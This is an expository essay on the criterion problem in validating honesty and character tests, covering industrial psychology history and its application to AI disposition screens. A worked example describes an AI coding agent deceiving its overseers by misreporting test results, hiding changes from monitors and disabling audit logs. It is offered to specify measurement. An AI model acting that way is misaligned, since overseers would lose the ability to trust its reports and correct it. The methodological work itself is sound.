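# The criterion problem in validating tests of conduct and character

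## What the criterion problem is

A test of honesty or character is worth using only if people who score well on it go on to behave better than people who score badly. The conduct the test should predict is its criterion. To check the test, an investigator needs a criterion measure, which is a record, rating or score that stands in for that conduct. The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a measure good enough to judge the test by. Industrial and organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have struggled with it for about a century. Developers of artificial intelligence now face it too when they try to test how their models will behave.

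Suppose a retail chain gives every job applicant an integrity test, a questionnaire about honesty and attitudes to theft. After two years the chain wants to know whether the test works, but it can check the results only against supervisors' ratings of each employee and a list of the people it dismissed for misconduct. Neither measures honesty directly. A rating is the opinion of a supervisor who watches the employee for part of the day, and a dismissal happens only when somebody notices the misconduct, can prove it and chooses to act.

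Many employers are in this position. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 104 studies of such tests. It started from researchers' complaint that the evidence lacked rigor and relied on unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. Independent researchers and stricter methods can partly address that complaint, but they don't help a study whose criterion measure was poor.

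### What a validity coefficient measures

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual way to check a test, which is to give the test, obtain an independent criterion measure for the same people, and compute the correlation between the two. The test is called the predictor, and the correlation is its validity coefficient.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. To compute it, the investigator first standardizes both sets of scores, expressing each score as its distance above or below the average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). The investigator then multiplies each person's two standardized scores and averages the products. If people who are above average on the test are mostly above average on the criterion measure too, the products are mostly positive and so is the correlation.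 If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel and the correlation is near zero.

The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), written for a study of job performance in the American military, illustrates a correlation of .40 between test scores and job performance with a hypothetical group of 400 people. Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 were unacceptable at the job and 2 were superior. Of the 100 with high scores, 2 were unacceptable and 15 were superior. Such a test would greatly help an employer choose whom to hire, but rejecting all the low scorers would also turn away 53 people able to do the work. The Council thought a correlation of this size was not unusual. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later concluded that the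 relationships between selection tests and criteria are considerably weaker than psychologists had believed.

A validity coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers agree, which in the retail chain's case are test scores and supervisors' ratings. Whether it is high or low, the coefficient doesn't show whether those ratings reflect employees' honesty.

The National Research Council also printed figures for Marine Corps riflemen that show how much a test's measured validity depends on the criterion. A single aptitude score correlated .51 with performance at land navigation, .13 with live rifle fire and .02 with hand grenades. Some of this spread arises because the shooting scores were less repeatable than the navigation scores, but the standard adjustment for that still leaves correlations of about .60 for navigation and .19 for live fire. Nobody can say whether the test is a good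 one for riflemen without first deciding what a good rifleman does.

### From sales commissions to combat

Psychologists met this problem early. Bingham and Freyd's *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926) describes a national corporation whose salesmen took a battery of tests at a series of sales conventions. The investigators planned to compare the scores with the commissions in the auditor's books. They learned only afterwards that commissions were an unfair measure of selling ability, because territories differed grossly and the company had set its quotas on a poor basis. They turned to ratings, but the branch managers and the home-office executives disagreed. The only measure left was length of service, which the executives themselves did not think much of, and the investigators abandoned the study.

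They admitted this, but most of their successors used whatever measure was convenient, usually training grades or supervisors' ratings. *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion*, another chapter of the National Research Council's study, describes how the Second World War exposed the problem with doing so. The Army Air Forces needed tens of thousands of pilots and used psychological tests to choose them. To check the tests, the psychologists sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Slightly more than 70 percent failed, ranging from everyone in the lowest of the nine score bands to 23.9 percent in the highest. The tests predicted very well who would finish training.

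But the purpose of the training was to produce men who could fight. In the Navy's program, a group under Captain John Jenkins asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not. The pilots gave 4,325 names. None of the tests devised to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army found the same with its own measures of combat performance.

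The result showed that researchers cannot assume a test that sorts trainees very well will also identify good combat pilots. It did not prove that the tests were useless for combat. The men who reached the Pacific had already passed through selection and training, so most of the low scorers who might have revealed a difference were missing. The nominations were also opinions, and pilots may have named their friends.

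In a 1946 article, "Validity for What?", Jenkins wrote that psychologists had learned that criterion measures do not come ready-made. He remarked that the journals of 1920 to 1940 had published hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on the criteria those predictors were supposed to predict.

### Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

The terms psychologists still use for this came out of the same war. In *Problems and Techniques*, an account of the Army's testing program, Thorndike (1947) sorted criteria by how close they are to the final goal. He used the scheme again in a textbook, *Personnel selection* (1949), which defines the ultimate criterion as the complete final goal of a given kind of selection or training. For a bombardier, that goal might be to drop every bomb as precisely as possible on the designated target under combat conditions. Thorndike pointed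 out that even this is too simple, since the bombardier also had to fire a gun. A full statement of an ultimate criterion usually has many parts.

An immediate criterion is the first measure to become available, such as whether a trainee pilot graduates from primary flight school. Intermediate criteria arrive later and lie closer to the goal, such as a gunnery score in advanced training or a rating from a superior officer. Thorndike classed such a rating as intermediate even when it came from the combat theater, because the Air Forces ultimately cared about how a man would fight rather than how his superiors would rate him.

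For the retail chain, the immediate criterion might be whether a new clerk gets through the probation period. The supervisors' ratings and the dismissal list are intermediate criteria. The ultimate criterion is everything honest and dishonest that the clerk does while in the job, including what nobody sees, so no file could contain it all.

To check an intermediate criterion, an investigator could in principle collect near-ultimate data on one special group, find out which measures that are easier to obtain agree with it, and use those measures from then on. Thorndike recommended this but admitted that it was seldom possible. In the Air Forces, the combat records arrived late, incomplete and in no uniform format, so the psychologists had to do most of their work with criteria they had never compared with combat. They relied instead on arguments about whether a task called for the same skills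 as the real one. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, observed that investigators can check a predictor against a criterion but generally have no further standard for checking the criterion measure itself.

Thorndike considered stable, irrelevant variation in a criterion measure far worse than random error. Random error weakens every correlation, but a larger sample makes up for it. Stable, irrelevant variation is worse because a test can correlate with it. His example was a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school, where trainees have to read and write, but is useless for finding men who can hit an attacking fighter. The test would have a respectable validity coefficient even though the Air Forces would be using it to select good readers.

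### Deficiency and contamination

Brogden and Taylor systematically classified these faults in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), after complaining that psychologists who insisted on validation had put little effort into constructing criteria. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts their classification into a list of four faults.

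Criterion deficiency is the part of the ultimate criterion that the measure leaves out. Suppose the retail chain dismisses people for stealing stock but has never dismissed anyone for lying to customers about a warranty. A salesman who tells that lie every day has a spotless record, so a test that correctly marked him as dishonest would count as wrong.

Criterion contamination is variation in the criterion measure that comes from something other than the conduct of interest. SIOP describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a selection test and then rates the employee's work. Knowing the score may raise the rating. The test would then correlate with the rating partly because the score influenced it. This is why Cronbach and Meehl specify an "independent" criterion measure.

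The other two faults arise in the scoring. Scale unit bias means that the steps on a scale are unequal, as when a clerk must improve far more to move from 1 to 2 than from 4 to 5. Criterion distortion means that several elements are combined with the wrong weights, as when a late arrival counts as much as a forged invoice in a conduct score.

Deficiency and contamination harm some tests more than others. The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor, noted that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor, and that deficiency is most serious when the criterion omits conduct the predictor would have forecast. The Council also cited Cronbach's warning that a flawed criterion may raise the apparent validity of one test while lowering that of another. An employer comparing two tests could then buy the wrong one.

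### How the worse test can look better

An invented example shows how this happens. Among the influences that make supervisors' ratings less accurate, SIOP lists how much the supervisor likes the subordinate. Suppose that in the retail chain liking counts for exactly as much as conduct:

rating = 0.5 × conduct + 0.5 × likeability + noise

All three named quantities are standardized. Conduct and likeability are uncorrelated, so a pleasant clerk is no more and no less honest than a surly one. The noise is independent of everything else, the tests included. Under these assumptions the correlation between any test and the rating is a simple sum:

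validity coefficient = 0.5 × (test's correlation with conduct) + 0.5 × (test's correlation with likeability)

The noise drops out of the sum because it is unrelated to the test. Suppose the chain tries two tests. Test A mostly measures charm. Test B measures honesty fairly well, but likeable people score slightly below average on it, perhaps because the candor that earns a high score also annoys people.

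| | Correlation with conduct | Correlation with likeability | Validity coefficient against ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Test B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |

Test A appears to be more than twice as good as Test B, but it is less than half as good at predicting conduct. If the scores follow the usual bell curve and the chain hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, Test A will raise the average conduct of its staff by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.40 for Test B. The chain will buy Test A, and when it sees two years later that its ratings have gone up, it will conclude that it chose well.

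Neither more data nor more consistent ratings would correct the chain's error. Using ten thousand employees instead of two hundred would only make the chain surer of the 0.35 and the 0.15. Half the variance of the rating in this example is noise, and removing all of it would raise both coefficients in the same proportion, to about 0.49 and 0.21, with Test A still ahead. (This fits Gottfredson's observation that, given enough people, an unreliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a reliable one, as long as both measure the same kind of performance.) Nothing in the two columns would reveal the error. To discover it, the chain would need either a measure of likeability or a record of conduct that likeability does not influence.

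A shop has good reason to want likeable clerks, but the vendor sold Test A as a test of honesty. Likeability is a separate goal, which the shop could measure openly as likeability.

### After 1950

*The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews work on the problem since 1917. It describes a shift away from "brute prediction", in which any criterion would do if a test could predict it, toward calls for researchers to validate the criteria as well. *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* counts thousands of articles on criteria since 1950, but progress has been modest. In 1983 Landy and Farr summed up three decades of research and judged accurate measurement of work performance to be as elusive as ever. Gottfredson thought that Wherry's 1957 quip, that psychologists did not know what they were doing but took great care over it, still fitted the field.

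### The same problem for AI models

A disposition screen is a test that a developer uses to try to find out how an AI model tends to behave, in order to decide whether to deploy it and under what restrictions. The developer's reasons for wanting one are much like the retail chain's, but more is at stake. The developer has to decide before the conduct takes place. Once the model is in use, a great many copies may be working with nobody monitoring them, and all of them will share any bad tendency. Tests of what a model can do don't show what it will do when it has the chance.

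Some of the first attempts to test language models borrowed questionnaires from human psychology and ran into a problem like the one Jenkins described. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models endorse the view that one should think before acting, and then often recommend impulsive actions. A model's description of itself may therefore predict its behavior poorly, but a researcher needs a measure of the behavior to establish that. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, uses practical tasks as its criterion instead of the artificial scenarios common in earlier work. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) surveys the behavioral checks other researchers have used and finds that many rely on items whose link to the trait nobody has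 independently validated, or on tasks that still resemble questionnaires. A questionnaire may agree with such a check only because the two share a format.

Investigators can, with effort, get better criterion measures for everyday conduct such as rudeness, bias or bad advice, because the conduct occurs and somebody can record it. But the conduct a developer most needs to foresee is a deliberate act by a model that does catastrophic harm, and there is no recorded case of one. The retail chain's dismissal list was a poor record of theft, but it included some thieves. A list of AI catastrophes would show none for every model so far. Because the entries are identical, their standard deviation is zero. Calculating a validity coefficient would mean dividing by that zero, so a disposition screen's validity coefficient against this criterion is undefined.

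## Specifying the conduct to be predicted

Before looking for a criterion measure, whether for people or for AI models, an investigator has to write down what conduct the test should predict. According to Gottfredson, the organization first decides what it wants to achieve, then describes the conduct it believes will serve that goal, and only then looks for measures of that conduct or builds them. The description is itself a guess about what matters, and the people involved often have to negotiate it. If the investigator later has to settle for a substitute measure, the description at least makes clear what conduct it stands for.

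An investigator who instead lets the available records define the conduct to be predicted can be fooled by chance. Suppose the retail chain has ten records for each of 200 clerks, including lateness, till shortages and customer complaints, and correlates its integrity test with all ten. Suppose also that the test is worthless and the records are unrelated to one another. Each correlation has a 5 percent chance of passing the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If lateness passes and the chain decides that punctuality was always part of what it meant by honesty, it will wrongly conclude that the test is valid.

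Even when a test predicts something, researchers can choose the wrong criterion for it, because they tend to choose whatever is best recorded. A time clock records lateness to the minute while most theft goes unrecorded, so random error weakens a test's correlation with lateness less than its correlation with theft. Gottfredson reports a worry that the American military, by relying on training grades, was turning away people who could have done jobs that need little academic skill.

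### Acts or results

The specification must say whether the criterion is what people do or the results of what they do. *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) describes a consensus among psychologists since the 1980s that performance is the actions people take that contribute to the organization's goals. Knowledge, skill and personality help to produce performance, and sales or salary may result from it, but none of these is performance. The argument for leaving results out is that they depend on more than a person's actions, as the salesmen's commissions depended on their territories.

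Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, define performance more broadly, to include "outcomes that employees engage in or bring about" as well as actions. The two definitions differ little in practice, because Campbell and Wiernik accept a result as a measure of performance if it is almost entirely under the individual's control, and a result that an employee can fairly claim to have brought about often meets that condition.

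The difference between an act and its outcome matters more with misconduct. A clerk who tries the safe and finds it locked causes no loss, while a clerk who forgets to lock the stockroom may cause a large one if a thief happens to walk by. A criterion based on losses would rate the would-be thief as the more honest of the two. But the employer also cares about losses, and a criterion that counted only acts would treat stealing a pen the same as stealing the payroll. It is therefore sensible to classify misconduct by the act and to record the harm it did or could have done separately, as its severity.

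### One score or several

The chain now has several kinds of conduct to track, such as stealing stock, lying to customers and bullying colleagues. It could combine them into a composite criterion or keep them separate as multiple criteria, a choice psychologists argued over for decades.

The case for a composite is that the chain makes a single decision, whether to hire an applicant, so at some point it must weigh everything together. *Comparative Evaluation of Performance Using Multiple Criteria*, a 1963 article, recommends deriving a single measure to distinguish among competing people or products, provided the measure suits the specific purpose and accounts for how the criteria relate to one another. Money is the obvious common scale. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, put the standard deviation of the value of employees' output at no less than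 40 percent of the average salary for the job. In a job that pays $40,000, someone at the 84th percentile therefore produces at least $16,000 a year more than an average worker. A dollar scale works well for theft but badly for bullying, because the chain would have to make up a dollar value for the harm.

Those who prefer multiple criteria object that a sum conceals which conduct the test predicts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test correlates .40 with refraining from theft and zero with telling customers the truth, and that the two kinds of conduct are uncorrelated. If the chain standardizes both measures and weights them equally, the test's validity coefficient against the composite is .40 divided by the square root of 2, or .28. The coefficient rises to .38 if theft gets three times the weight of lying and falls to .13 if lying gets three times the weight of theft, though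 the test and the clerks are the same. Someone who saw only the .28 would not learn that the test fails to predict lying.

Campbell and Wiernik offer a way to use both an overall performance score and separate scores for each kind of conduct. Ratings of different parts of a job almost always correlate, which produces a general factor. They argue that this factor comes partly from causes the parts share, such as ability and conscientiousness, and partly from errors the measures share, rather than from any single underlying quality. An overall score is therefore something people construct by choosing weights for the parts. A promotion decision needs such a score, but the parts still have different predictors. So the chain should validate its test against each kind of conduct separately, then combine the results for the hiring decision using weights that it fixed beforehand and can defend.

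### Which acts belong together

Psychologists who study work usually distinguish three broad kinds of conduct. Task performance is doing the job itself, such as serving customers and balancing the till. Organizational citizenship is helpful conduct beyond the minimum, such as covering for a sick colleague. Counterproductive work behavior is deliberate conduct that harms the organization or its members. Campbell and Wiernik, drawing on Bennett and Robinson (2000) among others, report that this behavior divides into deviance against the organization and deviance against individuals. They suggest a further division between actively attacking the target and avoiding or undermining it.

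| Target | Active harm | Avoiding or undermining |
|---|---|---|
| The organization | Theft, sabotage | Unexcused absence, drug abuse |
| Individuals | Bullying, physical abuse | Gossip, favoritism |

Drug abuse is in the first row, even though it might seem to harm mainly the user, because it correlates with conduct against the organization. People who use drugs at work tend to avoid work, or to do it badly or unsafely.

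Studies that measured both counterproductive behavior and citizenship found that they are separate dimensions with different causes. A clerk can be generous to colleagues and still steal. A scale should therefore not mix the two kinds of item. If the chain's conduct score added points for volunteering and subtracted them for theft, a clerk who volunteers and steals could get the same score as an honest clerk who does neither. Counterproductive behaviors do, however, share a strong general factor. People who do one harmful thing are more likely to do others, so an investigator has some reason to expect that a test that predicts one will predict the rest.

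All of this describes people, but Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, adapted 28 constructs from psychology and related fields for AI, including altruism, conformity and Machiavellianism. Psychologists distinguish wanting power as a motive from valuing it as a principle. The battery keeps this distinction, but Romero and colleagues leave open whether it holds for artificial agents. The general factor may not apply to AI either. A model that lies to its users may or may not also sabotage code, and until someone has checked, a specification should list the acts one by one.

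### Typical and maximum conduct

In his textbook on testing, Cronbach separated tests of what people can do at their best from tests of what they ordinarily do. In his example, an employer wants to know whether an employee stays courteous in daily work, when she is not on her best behavior. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to the criterion in a study of supermarket cashiers. According to Cascio and Aguinis's summary in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2001), employees were more likely to work at their peak when they knew that someone was watching closely, and their peak performance correlated only slightly with their everyday performance. Across later studies the correlation is about .42, so the two share less than a fifth of their variance.

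According to *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), people perform at their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a period short enough to keep up the effort. Everyone tries hard under those conditions, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly due to ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this by having 138 people look up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Under maximum conditions, people tried harder, and their performance correlated less with effort and more with ability.

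The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork over a term, to measure typical performance, and over five days of maximum effort. Ability and motivation both predicted the term ratings, but only ability predicted the five-day ratings. However, only 79 of the students had taken the motivation interviews. Sackett himself complained in 2007 that few studies had compared typical and maximum performance fairly, with the same measure at the same time.

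Cascio and Aguinis point out that employers usually give selection tests under maximum conditions and then compare the scores with a criterion collected under typical conditions. They think this mismatch may partly explain why validity coefficients seldom exceed about .50. The mismatch is worse for an honesty test, because honesty depends on what people choose to do, and being watched removes the choice. Nearly every clerk can keep from stealing from the till for an afternoon while the manager stands there. The criterion for an honesty test therefore has to be how clerks behave when they believe nobody is watching.

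"Typical" should not be read as "average", though. Gottfredson would have an investigator decide, among other things, whether the average level of performance matters, or its consistency, or the share of it that falls below an acceptable limit. A clerk who is honest on 249 working days and steals everything in the safe on the 250th has a high average for honesty, which hides the theft.

Researchers who test AI models make the same distinction between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. A harmful act usually requires both. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, warn that common tests of propensity confuse the two when the situations vary in difficulty. A model that never deceived anyone during a test may have been honest, or it may have lacked the skill to deceive, in which case a more capable successor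 could behave differently.

They also point out that with a propensity, unlike a capability, more is not always better. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, so a model succeeds only if its aversion to risk falls within a band. In simplified form, their equation is:

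P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the model's level of the propensity, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first σ is small when θ is below the band and the second is small when θ is above it, so their product forms a hill. The constant *a* sets how steep the sides are, and *A* scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and leaves the ordinary curve for an ability. Propensities estimated this way on one set of tasks predicted behavior on others. However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested only four propensities, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge, on models they had deliberately pushed in one direction or the other. Deception was not among the four. The band is still useful for writing a specification, because an AI agent can report too much as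 well as too little. If it reports none of its failures, it hides them from its overseers, but if it reports every keystroke, they will struggle to find the failures.

### What has the disposition

When the retail chain tests a clerk, it knows who took the test, but it is less obvious what a developer is testing when it tests an AI. It may be the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), a persona (the character the model adopts under a particular set of instructions), or a deployed system, in which software around the model (a scaffold) supplies tools, breaks up tasks and passes messages along.

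The evidence suggests that a result for one of these may not hold for another. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five sets of instructions, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and scored the 25 combinations for value alignment. The instructions accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the model for 21 percent, so the weights carry some disposition that persists across prompts. These percentages depend on which models and instructions were compared. Five sharply different personas will produce large differences in scores, whereas a company that always uses the same instructions would see no variation from that source.

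A model's conduct also depends on its scaffold. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scored models on how far their answers supported verification. One scaffold raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00 but had no measurable effect on the older GPT-4o. A developer therefore cannot test a model without its scaffold and then apply a standard correction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models with and without scaffolds and found that the effect also varied between safety benchmarks.

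A model's character can change even when its instructions stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to their default helpful persona, and found that a model can drift away from it in some kinds of ordinary conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the model as a simulator of characters and proposes that a persona is a stable region in a space of possible dispositions. If that is right, a screen of short exchanges samples one region and provides little evidence of how the model behaves after leaving it.

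The unit should be whatever the decision is about. A company deciding whether to deploy a particular agent should test that agent with its actual instructions and tools, in sessions as long as the real ones. A developer about to release weights for anyone to build on is responsible for the weights themselves, so it needs to test them with a wide sample of the instructions and scaffolds that other people will use.

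The specification must also name the situations it covers. *Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of the environment and measured how each changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior. Models at every level of capability responded to instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently or to avoid misaligned actions, and the more capable models were more sensitive to a conflict between goals. The institute chose to study these relative effects instead of absolute rates. An absolute rate means little without an estimate of how often each kind of situation occurs, and nobody can provide one for situations that do not yet exist.

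### A worked specification

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain its billing code, and engineers oversee the agent by reading its reports and questioning it. The company wants a disposition screen for the requirement that the agent "does not deceive the people overseeing it". Two people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent met the requirement as worded.

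The overseers are the engineers and any automated monitor working on their behalf. Lying to a customer is serious, but it has a different target and should be counted separately. Deception of overseers includes false statements about the work, misleading omissions from a report that an engineer asked to be complete, tampering with logs, and disguising a change so that a reviewer will miss it. Open refusals and fiction that an engineer requested are not deception. Volunteering problems that nobody asked about is closer to citizenship, so the company should score it on a separate scale.

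Deception in the ordinary sense requires intent, which nobody can confidently infer from a transcript. Whether the engineers were misled is easier to establish, but if only successful lies count, the agent's score will improve whenever the engineers become more alert. A workable rule is to count a statement as deceptive if the agent had information showing that it was false or misleading, and if it would mislead a reasonable engineer about something that matters for oversight. This rule will sometimes count carelessness as deception, as when the agent overlooks a failure in its own log. The company can mark those cases as doubtful and compute its results with and without them.

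| What the agent does | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that all tests passed when its log shows two failures | Yes | It had the contrary information |
| Reports that all tests passed because the testing tool was broken | No | It had no contrary information |
| Hides a change from a monitor, but an engineer notices | Yes | The attempt is enough |
| Declines to reveal a customer's password and says so | No | Nobody is misled |
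| Says "the main tests passed" to avoid mentioning the others | Yes | True, but misleading |

The company then has to define an opportunity to deceive, because an agent with nothing to hide has no occasion to lie. Here it is any task in which the agent has information that the engineers would want and that reflects badly on its work. Suppose Agent A and Agent B each complete 10,000 tasks. Agent A meets 100 opportunities and deceives in 20 of them. Agent B has harder work, meets 1,000 opportunities and deceives in 50. Agent A looks better if the company counts by task, because it deceives in 0.2 percent of its tasks and Agent B in 0.5 percent. But Agent A deceives in 20 percent of its opportunities, compared with only 5 percent for Agent B. If the company gave Agent A the harder work and its rate per opportunity held, the company should expect about 200 deceptions instead of Agent B's 50.

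The period might be the first 90 days of use. People's relative performance shifts over time, even in routine jobs. Cascio and Aguinis cite a study of sewing machine operators in which the correlation between one month's output and another's shrank as the months grew further apart. An agent's weights may stay the same for 90 days, but if the company changes the agent's instructions or tools, it has changed the unit it tested, and the period should end.

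The company could grade severity at three levels. Misreporting a test on a draft is minor, misreporting one on code that will charge customers is serious, and disabling an audit log and concealing it is grave. The company should report the grades separately and decide in advance whether a single grave act is enough for the agent to fail, whatever its overall rate. If the grades were combined into a weighted total, a few hundred honest reports about drafts could offset disabling the audit log and hiding it.

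Readers will apply the specification differently, however carefully the company words it. In Romero and colleagues' battery, one language model wrote test items to a rubric and recorded the range of levels on a seven-level scale for which a given answer would be correct. A second model judged the items by the same rubric without seeing the recorded range. The two ranges were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2 percent of the items, but matched exactly for only 30.5 percent. Before collecting any data, the company should have two engineers separately apply its specification to a few dozen old transcripts, then rewrite every clause on which they disagree.

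## Ratings by supervisors and AI graders

Supervisors' ratings are the most common measure of job performance, so they are the criterion that validators most often have to use. A supervisor sees some of what an employee does, remembers part of it, judges how much it matters, and decides what to write on the form. An AI grader does something similar when it scores another model's conduct from a transcript, and it can make some of the same errors, though psychologists have studied supervisors' ratings for far longer.

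### How a supervisor arrives at a rating

Supervisors and coworkers have little chance to see most counterproductive work behavior. They are more likely to hear a clerk swear at a colleague than to notice him daydreaming or learn that he has discussed confidential information with an outsider, and they miss much of the swearing too. Employees' self-ratings agree better with observers' ratings when other people can see the acts being rated. If the retail chain asks its supervisors about misconduct in general, their answers will therefore reflect rudeness better than theft.

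Longer acquaintance helps somewhat. Rothstein (1990) examined ratings of 9,975 employees in 79 organizations and found that interrater reliability, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people, rose with the number of months the raters had known the employee. Most of the gain came in the first 12 months, so the chain would do better to collect ratings after its clerks have been in the job for a year. Still, a year of acquaintance doesn't help with conduct that neither supervisor can see, and the two may agree more partly because they have had time to hear the same gossip.

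A supervisor rating a clerk has to recall months of his conduct from memory, and the wording of the form affects how she does it. Some forms ask how often the clerk did something. Others ask whether she agrees that he does it, which encourages her to consider what sort of person he is, and a single memorable incident can lead her to agree strongly. This can lead to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects the rating of each separate quality. For example, a supervisor who thinks well of a helpful clerk may rate him as honest without any evidence about his honesty.

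Spector, Bauer and Fox (2010), in *Measurement Artifacts in the Assessment of Counterproductive Work Behavior*, tested how much the questionnaire's wording affects the results. They started from a 2005 meta-analysis by Dalal, in which misconduct and helpfulness correlated −.60 when supervisors did the rating but only −.12 when employees rated themselves. Spector and colleagues gave matching questionnaires to 259 employees, mostly young people recruited from university classes, and to their supervisors. They randomly assigned each pair either the agreement wording or the frequency wording. With the agreement wording, the negative correlation between misconduct and helpfulness was significantly stronger in supervisors' ratings than in employees' in every comparison. With the frequency wording, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

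Employees have reasons to conceal their misconduct, so the −.12 isn't necessarily the true correlation. But the wording of a form cannot change how clerks behave, so a correlation that depends on the wording must come partly from the form. Overlapping questions have a similar effect, because many helpfulness scales include items that concern misconduct, such as not taking extra breaks. When Spector and colleagues added such items to a helpfulness scale one at a time, its negative correlation with misconduct grew stronger at 29 of 32 steps. This is another reason to keep the two kinds of item apart. The chain should also ask how many times each act occurred.

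### What the supervisor thinks matters

Even supervisors who know the same facts may rate a clerk differently. Rotundo and Sackett (2002), in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*, asked 504 managers in 15 organizations to rate imaginary employees. Each manager read 34 profiles, two of them repeats, and rated each employee's overall performance from 1 to 5. Each profile contained one statement about the employee's tasks, one about citizenship and one about counterproductive behavior. One cashier, for example, rarely made errors with change, always attended store functions and never gossiped. Rotundo and Sackett combined the statements at random, so the three kinds of conduct were almost uncorrelated, and a regression for each manager could show how much each kind affected the ratings.

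On average, the weights were .50 for task performance, .29 for citizenship and −.52 for misconduct. Managers differed widely, however, and their weights for misconduct ranged from −.21 to −.79. Most gave similar, large weights to tasks and misconduct, but 54 gave most weight to tasks and 33 to misconduct. These differences were not explained by which employer the managers worked for. Although the managers within each job had read identical profiles, their scores correlated only .71 to .79.

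These weights change a validity coefficient just as the weights in a composite do, but nobody chose them openly. Suppose an integrity test correlates .40 with refraining from misconduct and is unrelated to everything else that influences the rating. Its validity coefficient would be .21 using the average manager's ratings, .08 using those of the manager who gave misconduct the least weight, and .32 using those of the manager who gave it the most.

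Real ratings probably reflect misconduct less than these weights suggest. Rotundo and Sackett made all three kinds of conduct vary equally in their profiles, but serious misconduct is uncommon in most workplaces. When they reanalyzed their data to give profiles with serious misconduct less influence, the weight of misconduct fell and that of task performance rose. If a manager knows of no thieves among her clerks, theft cannot explain differences in their ratings. An overall rating is therefore a deficient criterion for honesty, even when the supervisor values honesty highly. Rotundo and Sackett recommend rating each kind of conduct separately instead.

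Supervisors' ratings also tend to agree more when they are collected for research. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found an interrater reliability of .61 for research ratings and .45 for administrative ones. A supervisor whose rating will decide a clerk's bonus may be generous to avoid a quarrel or harsh because the budget is tight, while the next shift's supervisor may have neither reason. The chain should collect ratings solely for the validation study and promise supervisors that the results won't go into anyone's personnel file. This should make the ratings more consistent, but supervisors will know no more than before about who steals.

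### How far supervisors agree

For many years psychologists took .52 as the standard figure for the interrater reliability of supervisors' job performance ratings. It came from a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), which also found that supervisors agreed with one another more than coworkers did. In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), Zhou and colleagues pooled 132 independent samples, using a method that keeps a few very large studies from dominating the average, and found a reliability of .65. Agreement was lower for managers (.57) than for other employees (.68), so Zhou and colleagues advise against applying one figure to every job.

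Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also estimated interrater reliability at .65, but used a different method. They argued that earlier estimates were too low because many studies compared ratings from an employee's direct supervisor with ratings from someone more senior who knew the employee less well. Only 22 samples met their requirement that both raters directly supervise the employee.

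Under the usual assumptions, a reliability of .52 means that 52 percent of the variance in ratings is common to the two supervisors and the rest is specific to one or the other. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, broke the variance down further, using two data sets of more than 2,000 managers each. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. If one rater's scores for a manager tend to be high or low across all the dimensions, and the other raters' scores don't show the same tendency, it is due to the rater.

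| Source of variance | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, general and specific | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

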